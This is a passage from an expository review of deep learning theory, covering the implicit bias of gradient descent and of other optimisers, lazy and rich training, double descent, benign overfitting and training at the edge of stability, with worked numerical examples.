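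Their analysis shows that depth has this effect because, with N factors, each singular value σ changes during training at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N). Suppose two singular values are 0.1 and 0.01, and a small increase in either would reduce the loss equally. With one factor they grow at the same speed. With two factors the larger grows 10 times as fast, and with three about 22 times as fast. A few singular values therefore become large first, and training can fit the data while the rest are still negligible.

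Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the matter with a table of four numbers. Three of the entries are known, and the top left one, x, is free:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Setting x to zero minimises the nuclear norm, and minimising any other norm also keeps x within a finite range. A table of rank one would need x × 0 to equal 1 × 1, which is impossible, but a very large x comes close. If the bottom right entry were 0.01 instead of 0, for example, x = 100 would give rank one exactly. Under gradient flow from a suitably balanced start, the determinant of the table keeps its sign. If it starts out positive, x must grow without limit to keep it positive as training pushes the bottom right entry towards 0 and the other two known entries towards 1. Razin and Cohen proved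 that, with a probability of at least one half over random starts, every norm of the table grows towards infinity while the table approaches rank one.

So no norm can describe what training minimises here, though rank roughly can. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) reached a compatible conclusion, that gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialisation greedily searches for low-rank solutions, raising the rank step by step.

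A low-rank bias is not always helpful. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a deep linear classifier in which the features of each example are themselves free weights. In a shallow version, training without regularisation spreads the classes as far apart in angle as possible. With more layers, arrangements of lower rank can reach a lower loss, because a matrix of fixed overall size has larger singular values when fewer of them are nonzero, and multiplying the layers' matrices together amplifies the difference. For ten classes and a product of five matrices, the full arrangement has rank 9, and an arrangement of rank 2 gives outputs about 20 times as large for the same size of weights. The network's predictions become more confident while the classes are less well separated, so Garrod and colleagues suspect that such solutions generalise worse.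 They also found that in very wide networks, random initial weights steer early training towards higher rank, which may be why the low-rank arrangements are rare in practice.

### Lazy and rich training

The pull towards low rank requires small initial weights, and large ones lead to a different kind of training. For example, if a coefficient β is written as u² − v², and u and v both start at α, then β starts at zero whatever α is. If the data require β = 1 and α is 10, u only has to move to about 10.025 and v to about 9.975, a change of 0.25%. If α is 0.01, u has to grow a hundredfold.

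In the first case, called lazy training, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights hardly change, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features are those derivatives at the start of training. In rich training, which happens when α is small, the derivatives change a lot and the network's internal features adapt to the task.

The theory of lazy networks is nearly complete. Jacot and colleagues began it in 2018 with the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel multiplies the output's derivatives at x and x′ with respect to each weight, then sums these products over all the weights. The total measures how far a small training step on x′ will move the output at x. Training on a picture of a cat might change the output for another cat a lot and the output for a lorry very little. In a lazy network these influences stay fixed throughout training, so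 one can calculate them from the initial weights and predict the result. The minimum-norm argument applies again, so training reaches the exact fit nearest to the initial weights.

Theorists first found lazy training in extremely wide networks, where each weight needs to move only slightly because so many move together. Chizat and colleagues then showed that the scale of the output matters more than the width. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of their experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the weights of the 200 units grow and cluster around the directions of the three units' weights. With a large multiplier, they barely move, though the loss still falls. Very wide networks can also train richly if their final layer starts small enough.

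Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found an exact formula for the bias at every scale in between. Their model, a diagonal linear network, multiplies each input by its own coefficient βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and adds up the results. All the uᵢ and vᵢ start at α. If gradient flow fits the data exactly, it ends at the solution that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

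For large α this is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, as in ordinary regression. As α approaches zero, it behaves like the sum of their absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. Applied to the equation from the start of the section, with β₁ and β₂ in place of w₁ and w₂, the formula gives these end points:

| Initial scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
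| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

All four rows use the same model, data and loss, and start from the zero function. Yet across the rows the solution moves from the minimum-norm point almost to (0, 2.5), where the first input has zero weight.

Whether training is rich or lazy can decide whether a model generalises. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 inputs affect the answer. Up to constant factors, rich training needs about 5 × log 1,000 examples, or 35, to find the right coefficients, while lazy training needs about 1,000. Rich training's preference for zero coefficients doesn't give it this advantage when all the inputs matter a little.

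A moderately large α is enough for lazy training, but getting close to the rich limit can require an exponentially small one. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why it was hard to show the limiting behaviour clearly in experiments on matrix factorisation. Real networks may well train somewhere in between. Lazy theory tends to overestimate how much data they need because it leaves out feature learning, but Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model comes close to lazy training. A network can also start lazy and become rich later, which became one explanation of grokking.

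Step size also affects which solution gradient descent reaches. When a coefficient is a product of two weights, u × v, gradient flow (the limit of infinitely small steps) keeps u² − v² constant, so the starting point determines which of the many equivalent pairs it reaches. With a finite step size η, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the coefficient. Noisy training examples keep g away from zero, which gradually drives the two weights to equal size. Aladrah and colleagues used this effect to design a bias towards coefficients of +1 or −1, by writing each coefficient as v(3u² − v² + 3)/2. In their simulations, noisy training pushed coefficients towards those values about as well as an explicit penalty did. Large steps also act as an implicit penalty on curvature.

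### Other optimisers

Each of these results is about gradient descent, and changing the update rule changes the solution. On the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, starting from (0, 0), the effect is easy to calculate. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope, moves w₂ alone and ends at (0, 2.5). Adam, the commonest optimiser for large networks, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. With one example this makes both weights move at the same speed, so if Adam converges it ends at (1.67, 1.67). The three solutions are the smallest by three different measures:

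| Optimiser | Solution | What the solution minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Sum of squared weights |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute weights |
| Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute weight |

Soudry and colleagues saw such a difference when they trained a linear classifier on a small dataset in which one input varied over a much wider range than the other. Gradient descent approached the maximum-margin boundary, with or without momentum (a running average of past steps). After two million passes through the data, Adam had also classified every example correctly, but with a different boundary.

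Muon, an optimiser that some developers now use for large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It takes a running average of the gradient and sets all its singular values to roughly the same size. If the gradient has singular values 4 and 1, gradient descent moves four times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) showed that, for linear classifiers with several classes, Muon also converges to a maximum-margin solution, but with the size of the weight matrix measured by its largest singular value. For Adam, the corresponding measure is the largest single entry.

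Later in 2025, Baek, Song and Yun showed in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that batch size can also change which boundary an optimiser converges to. On some datasets, Adam converges to the same maximum-margin boundary as gradient descent when it uses one example per step, but not when it uses the whole dataset at each step. Because these theorems are about linear models, they show that optimisers can reach different solutions but don't predict how a large language model trained with Adam will differ from one trained with Muon.

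### How much depends on the optimiser

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping and colleagues tested whether generalisation depends on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which an early explanation had credited with keeping training out of narrow minima that fit the data but generalise badly. They trained a modern image classifier on CIFAR-10 using the entire training set at every step, and matched the accuracy of a well-tuned stochastic run, at over 95 per cent. This required more careful settings and an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient, which imitates an effect that theorists had attributed to small batches. Random sampling is therefore unnecessary if something else replaces its regularising effect. The experiment does not undermine the minimum-norm and maximum-margin results, since neither relies on noise.

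In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues went further and trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess-and-check, draws weights at random until they fit the data. This is the experiment that Wilson cites. Guess-and-check follows no path through the space of weights, so it can't have a bias that comes from the path, yet it matched stochastic gradient descent on small image-classification tasks. Chiang and colleagues therefore attributed the preference for good solutions mainly to the architecture.

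Guess-and-check is feasible only with very few examples. If each guess had a 50% chance of getting each of 20 yes-or-no labels right, a perfect fit would take about a million guesses, and each extra example would double that number. Random networks do somewhat better than coin flips on real pictures, but nobody could run the experiment on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The experimenter also has to choose the range from which the guesses are drawn, and that choice makes some solutions more likely than others.

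Peleg and Hein replied in 2024 with *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, which compared the two methods on networks of different shapes, again with few examples. Making networks wider improved those trained by stochastic gradient descent but not those drawn at random, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Making networks deeper harmed both about equally, which points to the architecture. At least on small problems, both the optimiser and the architecture contribute. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in networks of practical size, though Caruana and colleagues' results with conjugate gradient suggest that the optimiser's share can be large.

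### The missing complexity measure

Every learning method fails on some task, so a useful one must favour some solutions over others. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this failure with a "no free lunch" theorem. For any way of learning from m examples, there is a task that some function performs perfectly but on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/2 − m/(2N), where N is the number of possible inputs. A learner that memorises its examples and guesses on all other inputs has about this error.

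Gerbelot and colleagues describe a learner's bias with a complexity measure, which ranks functions from simple to complex. For linear regression, the measure is the sum of squared weights. Gradient descent started from zero provably finds the exact fit to the training data with the smallest such sum. That fit should generalise if the task has an accurate solution with small weights.

Vardi and Shamir proved in 2021, in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, that even for a single ReLU unit, the smallest nonlinear network, no informative function of the weights describes exactly which solution gradient flow reaches. The solution can be described approximately, since its weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data. In larger networks, approximate descriptions of this kind may be the best possible.

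Another approach is to estimate the bias instead of deriving it. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. If a trained network minimises the loss plus some hidden penalty, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss, so they search a family of penalties for the one that comes closest to doing this. The method recovered penalties that they had added themselves, as well as the squared-weight penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They also used it to estimate the effect of dropout in deep networks. The method can find only penalties in the chosen family, and a close match does not guarantee that training with the estimated penalty would reproduce the original network.

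Rudoler and colleagues note that rigorous results still mostly cover shallow or linear networks, matrix factorisation and idealised versions of gradient descent. Simon and colleagues describe the solvable nonlinear models as separate cases with no common framework. Nobody has yet proved that training a realistic deep network with the usual optimisers for a finite time minimises any particular complexity measure.

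## Double descent as models grow (2018)

When gradient descent starts from zero in a linear model, it reaches the minimum-norm solution. This solution may still predict badly, and its quality may change as the model grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) plotted test error against model size, including sizes beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit every training example exactly. The error followed the textbook U-shaped curve up to a peak at the threshold, then fell again, usually to below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent.

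### The first curves

One of their models passes each picture through a set of fixed, randomly chosen wave functions and adds up the results, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. This amounts to a two-layer network whose first layer never changes, so training it is linear regression on the outputs of the waves. Where many exact fits existed, Belkin and colleagues chose the minimum-norm one. They trained the model on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and the threshold came at 10,000 waves. At that size the model was useless for classifying new digits. With more waves it improved greatly and overtook the best small model, and the limiting case of infinitely many waves did better still.

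Their explanation was that a larger model can fit the training data exactly in more ways, so an exact fit may be possible with smaller coefficients. They illustrated this by fitting ten points with a curve built from random ReLU units. The length of the coefficient vector, adjusted for the number of units, was about 695 with 40 units and about 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve was smoother. Smooth functions suit many real problems, so the larger model tends to predict better.

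Belkin and colleagues saw a similar curve in networks with one trained hidden layer. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, the peak came at about 40,000 weights, one for each combination of example and class. A network needs only about 50 hidden units to have that many weights. However, networks above the threshold started from random weights, while each network below it started from the trained weights of a smaller one, so that training error would fall as the networks grew. When every network started from random weights, the results were noisier, but Belkin and colleagues judged the double descent "still clearly discernible".

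Belkin and colleagues suggested that researchers had overlooked the peak because it is narrow and because regularisation and early stopping hide it. But some had seen it long before, as Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found it in minimum-norm linear classifiers trained on artificial data, by varying the number of examples instead of the number of weights. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved for particular settings that the error falls as the number of examples moves away from the number of weights in either direction. By 2000 Duin had published curves for real data that closely resemble those of 2018. Skurichina and Duin also improved a classifier at its peak by giving it extra inputs made of random numbers. These researchers knew the effect as peaking, according to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021).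 Belkin and colleagues added evidence that it extends to trained networks and to forests of decision trees.

### Wider networks, longer training and more data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in networks that people were using in practice. They trained ResNet18s, image classifiers with 18 layers and connections that skip some of them, at many widths up to the standard one. They also trained plainer five-layer image classifiers, and translation models built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. To make the effect easier to see, they gave some of the training pictures random wrong labels. They trained for a long time (4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets) and used no explicit regulariser in most runs.

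| Data | Network | Wrong labels | Peak as width grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer | None | Yes | No |
| Translation | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

Test error peaked where the networks were only just able to fit the training set. Making the training set harder to fit, by adding wrong labels, randomly altered copies of the pictures or more examples, moved the peak towards larger networks. Because wrong labels move the peak, capacity measures that ignore the labels cannot predict where it will be.

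To describe these shifts, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. This number depends on the architecture, the data, the optimiser and the length of training. They hypothesised that raising it reduces test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may increase test error when the two are close. They could not specify how close the two must be, and their 10 per cent cutoff for "almost zero" was a rule of thumb, so the hypothesis summarises the experiments well but gives few precise predictions.

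Effective complexity explains why a peak in test error can appear during training. A large network fits few examples after a few passes over the data and all of them after many, so its effective complexity crosses the threshold as it trains. When some of the training labels were wrong, a large network's test error fell, rose and fell again. In medium-sized networks that just reached zero training error, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early helped. The smallest networks kept improving throughout training.

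The same reasoning explains how more data can hurt. Extra examples usually reduce test error, but they also raise the threshold, sometimes to the size of a model that was previously well above it. Some of the translation models had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 sentences than after training on 4,000. Five-layer classifiers near the threshold did not improve when trained on four times as many pictures. There can therefore be no general theorem that adding an example or a unit of width never makes a network worse.

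Nakkiran and colleagues thought that the peak comes from a mismatch between the data and what the model can easily represent, and that random label errors are only one way to create that mismatch. They imagined replacing the random errors with errors from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect predictor could then get every label right, but the network would behave just as it does with random errors.

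### Why the error peaks

In linear regression, the whole curve can be calculated. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, considered n examples with p inputs each. In their simplest case, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the answer is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². The squares of the true weights sum to r². The excess risk is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the noiseless answer for a new example, and it depends on the ratio γ = p/n.

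Below γ = 1, least squares is unbiased, so the errors in the fitted weights come only from the noise. For normally distributed inputs, the expected total squared error in the weights is σ²p/(n − p − 1), which approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ) as n and p grow.

Above γ = 1, many exact fits exist and the minimum-norm one is a weighted sum of the n training inputs. It can therefore capture only the part of the true weights that lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by those inputs. On average, a random n-dimensional space contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true weights. The rest, r²(1 − n/p), is lost and becomes bias. The noise term is now σ²n/(p − n − 1). In the limit,

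excess risk = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

excess risk = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

With r² = 4 and σ² = 1, always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 4. The fitted models give the following:

| Weights per example, γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared length of fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 | 13.64 |
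| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 0.51 |

The peak is entirely variance, and a single training example is enough to show its cause. Suppose the input is 0.01, the true weight is 1 and the noise is 0.1, so the target is 0.11. A model with one weight fits this exactly only if the weight is 11. Now add a second input, equal to 1 in this example, whose true weight is zero. The minimum-norm fit is about (0.0011, 0.11). For a new example with both inputs equal to 1, the right answer is 1. The first model predicts 11, because fitting the noise through a tiny input requires a huge weight. The second predicts 0.11, because it fits the noise with small weights but loses most of the signal.

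With many examples, any combination of inputs that barely varies across the training set has the same effect as the tiny input. Fitting noise along such a combination takes large weights, which cause large errors on new examples that vary more along it. These combinations correspond to small singular values of the table of inputs. A random table tends to have a singular value very close to zero when it is square, but not when it is much taller than wide or much wider than tall. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) confirms that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is greatest when the numbers of weights and examples are equal.

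### When the large model wins

In this simplest case, the second descent never reaches the error of a good small model. The excess risk falls to 3 at γ = 2, then rises towards 4 as the fitted weights shrink towards zero, whereas a model with γ = 0.1 has an excess risk of only 0.11. The small model does better because it already contains every relevant input, so it has no bias, and it has fewer weights to estimate, so it picks up less noise. Small weights do not guarantee good predictions, since the model with the smallest weights in the table is barely better than predicting zero.

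The comparison changes if small models leave out relevant inputs. Hastie and colleagues treated the missing signal as extra noise that shrinks as the model gains inputs. For example, if r² is still 4, σ² is still 1 and the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + γ), no model below the threshold beats predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 4. The best model is now a large one, but its advantage is small: at γ = 6 the excess risk is 3.74.

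The gain is larger if the inputs are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, because each new input adds information about the same variables and the measurement errors average out. Hastie and colleagues found that the model's error then falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest for the largest models, as it often is for neural networks. Pictures plausibly have this structure, because neighbouring pixels show parts of the same object. The order in which inputs are added also matters. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) contrasts models whose inputs are chosen at random with models whose inputs are chosen using advance knowledge of which are most useful.

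These formulas describe neural networks only in the lazy regime, because in rich training the inputs to the last layer change as the network learns.

### Benign overfitting

At γ = 10, the model fits noisy answers exactly, but the noise adds only 0.11 to its excess risk. Nearly all the excess risk comes from lost signal. If the model also kept the signal, its predictions would be almost as good as the best possible ones, even though it fits noisy data exactly. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler called this benign overfitting, and in 2020 they worked out when it happens in minimum-norm linear regression.

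Their conditions concern how much the data vary in different directions. A few directions must vary strongly, far fewer than the number of examples n, and they should carry the signal. There must also be far more than n weak directions, with roughly similar variances, to absorb the noise. Finally, the total variance, divided by the largest variance in any one direction, must be small compared with n, or the weak directions will absorb the signal too. If k is the number of strong directions, the noise adds at most about

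σ² (k/n + n/R)

up to a constant factor. Here R is the effective number of weak directions: the square of the sum of their variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals their actual number when the variances are all the same.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with 10 strong inputs of variance 1 and 100,000 weak inputs of variance 0.001. k/n and n/R are both 0.01, so the noise adds about 0.02σ². The weak inputs add about 100 to the squared length of each example but hardly make different examples more alike. They therefore act like a built-in penalty on the strong inputs' weights, which end up about 9 per cent too small. The model has more than 100 weights per example and fits every noisy answer exactly, yet it loses less than 1 per cent of the signal.

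Each example has its own pattern of weak inputs, which the model uses to memorise that example's noise. A new example has a different pattern, so the memorised noise barely affects its prediction. The resulting function is a good predictor with a narrow spike at each training point.

Nakkiran and colleagues came across such spikes when they discussed their paper in a blog post, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019). They had fitted noisy points from a cubic curve with a polynomial of degree 1,000, and it followed the cubic closely. A reader noticed that their scaling of the polynomials favoured low degrees, and that with equal scaling the large model overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed, and found that a rescaled polynomial of degree 10,000 was fairly smooth apart from localised spikes, while one of degree 20 was inaccurate over a wider range and had a much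 higher test error. The second descent still occurred after rescaling, but whether the large model performed well depended on the scaling.

Benign overfitting requires strict conditions even in linear models. If the data has infinitely many directions, ranked by variance, and the variances fall as a fixed power of rank, no power meets all the conditions. The conditions are easier to meet when the number of low-variance directions grows with the amount of data.

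### Removing the peak

Because the peak comes from very large weights, it should disappear under ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and is the linear-model counterpart of weight decay. For the five ratios in the table above, the best penalty brings the excess risk to 0.70, 1.40, 1.71, 2.56 and 3.69. The error now rises with the number of weights, with no peak or second descent. Hastie and colleagues showed that, in this setting, well-tuned ridge regression beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio, and that one can find the right penalty by repeatedly holding out one example. *What causes the test error?* (2020) credits a later paper by Nakkiran and others with proving that optimal tuning also removes the peak for finite datasets.

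A penalty that is too weak lowers the peak without removing it. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer classifiers with weight decay on data with 20 per cent wrong labels, and still saw double descent, both as the networks grew and during training. The best penalty also depends on the data. When the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the best penalty for a very large model is close to zero, because the extra inputs already regularise it.

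Early stopping usually removes the peak too, since it ends training before the network fits the wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where a peak remained even when they stopped each network at its lowest test error. With this optimal early stopping, they never saw extra training data make results worse. Some researchers conclude, for example in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), that double descent has little practical importance.

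### The peak during training

The behaviour of linear models may also explain why test error can peak during training. Gradient descent learns quickly along directions in which the data vary a lot and slowly along the others. Suppose a fast part of the model first reduces its share of the test error from 1 to 0.5, then fits noise, so that its share rises back to 1. A slow part starts to learn only after that, and its share falls from 2 to 0.1. The total error goes from 3 to 2.5, back to 3 and finally to 1.1. Each part behaves as textbooks predict, and the delay between them causes the double descent.

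If this is right, removing the delay should remove the peak. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tested a related prediction with ResNet18s on CIFAR-10. The peak appeared only when the share of wrong labels exceeded a critical level, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the slow directions, which are those in which the pictures varied least. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) describes similar work by Heckel and colleagues, who attributed the peak to parts of the network learning at different times and reduced it by giving the layers different learning rates. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) tries to explain double descent and grokking together.

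### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the curves for simple models do not contradict the textbook, because the number of parameters mixes two kinds of growth. In their decision-tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. When the tree could grow no further, they added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. As they added leaves, the error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell steadily, and adding trees only reduced it. The second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues had switched from leaves to trees. By switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it.

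Curth and colleagues also found a less obvious switch of this kind in regression on random waves. Once there are more waves than examples, the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to a two-stage procedure. The first stage combines all the waves into n new features without using the labels, and the second fits one coefficient to each feature. Adding waves improves the features but does not increase the number of coefficients fitted to the labels. By controlling the two stages separately, Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks, some far from the interpolation threshold. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) also describes regression problems whose peak lies below the threshold.

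Curth and colleagues then replaced the number of parameters with an effective number. In all these models, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squares of these weights, averaged over new inputs. For instance, averaging the labels of the k nearest examples gives n/k. The error curves became U-shaped again when plotted against this number.

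The linear regression formula folds in the same way. If e is the effective number of parameters per example, then e equals the variance column of the table, because σ² is 1. At γ = 10 the model has ten weights per example but only 0.11 effective ones. Past the threshold, γ = 1 + 1/e, and substituting this into the formula gives

excess risk = e + 4/(1 + e)

which is a U with its lowest point at e = 1. So beyond the threshold, adding weights makes the model effectively simpler, and the textbook trade-off holds after all. But this measure of complexity is just the variance in other units. It shows that the second descent is a fall in variance, which the original formula had already shown, and one can calculate it only after choosing the training procedure.

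*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) instead measures complexity by how similar a model's features are for different inputs. On this measure, complexity keeps rising as random waves are added, and the second descent remains both there and for random forests. But in Belkin and colleagues' MNIST networks, the second descent starts exactly where they switched from reused to random starting weights, and the randomly started networks are less complex. The peak in that experiment may therefore be an artefact of the switch. This objection does not apply to Nakkiran and colleagues, who used the same initialisation method for networks of every size. Curth and colleagues limited their argument to simple models and left the question open for deep networks.

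Wilson does cover deep networks and denies that double descent is mysterious in them. The explanation again uses an effective number of parameters, this time based on the curvature of the loss. If the curvatures in different directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimensionality is the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + z) for some constant z. A direction counts as about one if its curvature is much larger than z and about zero if it is much smaller. Wilson shows that this number falls along with the test error during the second descent, both in a ResNet and in a linear model with random features. Training larger networks thus leads to solutions that depend on fewer directions and are easier to compress, so the countable-hypothesis bound can give better guarantees for them.

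Curth and colleagues object that the number does not fall in linear regression once there are more weights than examples. This depends on the choice of z, because as z approaches zero, every direction with any curvature counts as one and the total stays at n. Like the compression bounds, the measure does not explain why training finds simpler solutions as a deep network grows, even where it tracks the error well. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the simpler solutions to the implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent, which leads to good solutions "for reasons we don't yet understand". *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) offers an account based on data compression, but still finds that no existing framework explains double descent in full generality.

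### Other settings and large language models

Researchers continue to find the peak in new settings. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports one at the interpolation threshold in networks that generate pictures of faces by removing noise step by step. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) studied how to reconstruct a complete map, such as one of sea surface temperatures, from a few sensors. Whether the error peaks depends on the reconstruction method, the positions of the sensors and the measurement noise. A peak arises when the method greatly amplifies an unwanted signal, much as a tiny singular value does in regression.

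Large language models normally improve smoothly with size during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text, and show no such peak. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis, because developers usually train these models on more tokens than the models have weights and repeat most of the text only a few times, if at all. The models therefore stay well below the threshold at which they could fit every token, and in that range larger models do better. The transformers that did show a peak were small translation models, trained for many passes over at most 200,000 sentences. A large model is more likely to reach the threshold during fine-tuning if it makes many passes over a small dataset.

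## Gradient descent at the edge of stability (2021)

Many theorems about implicit bias assume that gradient descent takes very small steps. According to classical theory, training becomes unstable when the steps exceed a certain size, and theorists generally assumed that successful training stayed below this limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that neural networks usually train at the limit, and often slightly beyond it.

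### The textbook limit

Suppose the loss depends on one weight and has the shape of a parabola, ax²/2, where x is the distance from the best value and a is the curvature. The derivative is ax, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηa)x.

Let η be 0.1 and let x start at 1. If the curvature is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, giving −0.5, 0.25, then −0.125. The weight overshoots the minimum every time but gets closer to it. If the curvature is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and after 20 steps the weight is more than 3,000 away from the minimum. Training diverges once the multiplier drops below −1, which happens when the curvature exceeds 2/η, or 20 in this example.

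The curvature of a network's loss at its current weights varies by direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature, and its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the quadratic approximation to the loss predicts a growing oscillation along the sharpest direction.

Convergence proofs usually rely on a result called the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, a step lowers the loss by at least

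η(1 − ηℓ/2) × (squared length of the gradient)

This guarantees progress only when ℓ is below 2/η.

### What happens in networks

Cohen and colleagues used all the training examples at every step, so random sampling could not affect the results. They trained eleven small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a range of learning rates, with both squared loss and cross-entropy (the logistic loss extended to several classes).

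In one network with two hidden layers, trained at a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness stayed below the threshold of 600 but rose almost continuously. Cohen and colleagues called this rise progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as textbook theory predicts. About 215 steps later, the oscillation was large enough to make the loss jump, but training did not diverge. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it, and the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over long periods.

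Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, and it stopped at the new threshold. This showed that the old threshold had been limiting the sharpness. The same pattern appeared in a small transformer trained on text and in standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at a different threshold, which matched the one theory gives for that method.

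Keeping the sharpness below the threshold would have made training very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained one of the standard classifiers with steps small enough to imitate gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep training stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

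These results contradict the assumption that sharpness stays below 2/η during training, and the resulting conclusion that every full-batch step lowers the loss. Proofs that need either one do not apply to networks trained at practical learning rates. Wu and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that sharpness at the end of training was close to 2/η, and Jastrzębski and colleagues had in effect conjectured the full-batch result in 2020 without running full-batch experiments.

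### How the oscillation corrects itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained in *Self-Stabilization* why training does not diverge. The quadratic approximation treats the curvature as fixed, but in a network the curvature changes as the weights move. A loss with just two weights, x and s, is enough to show the effect:

loss = sx²/2 − s

The curvature along x is s. The second term makes gradient descent increase s, so it stands in for progressive sharpening. The derivative of the loss is sx for x and x²/2 − 1 for s, which gives the updates

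x becomes (1 − ηs)x

s becomes s + η(1 − x²/2)

The first update is the textbook one. In the second, x²/2 comes from the product sx², a third-order term that the quadratic approximation around x = 0 leaves out. It has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so its effect accumulates while x swings back and forth. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and a run that starts there goes as follows:

| Step | Size of x | Curvature s | What is happening |
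|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 20.0 | The curvature rises past the threshold |
| 10 | 0.45 | 20.9 | The oscillation grows |
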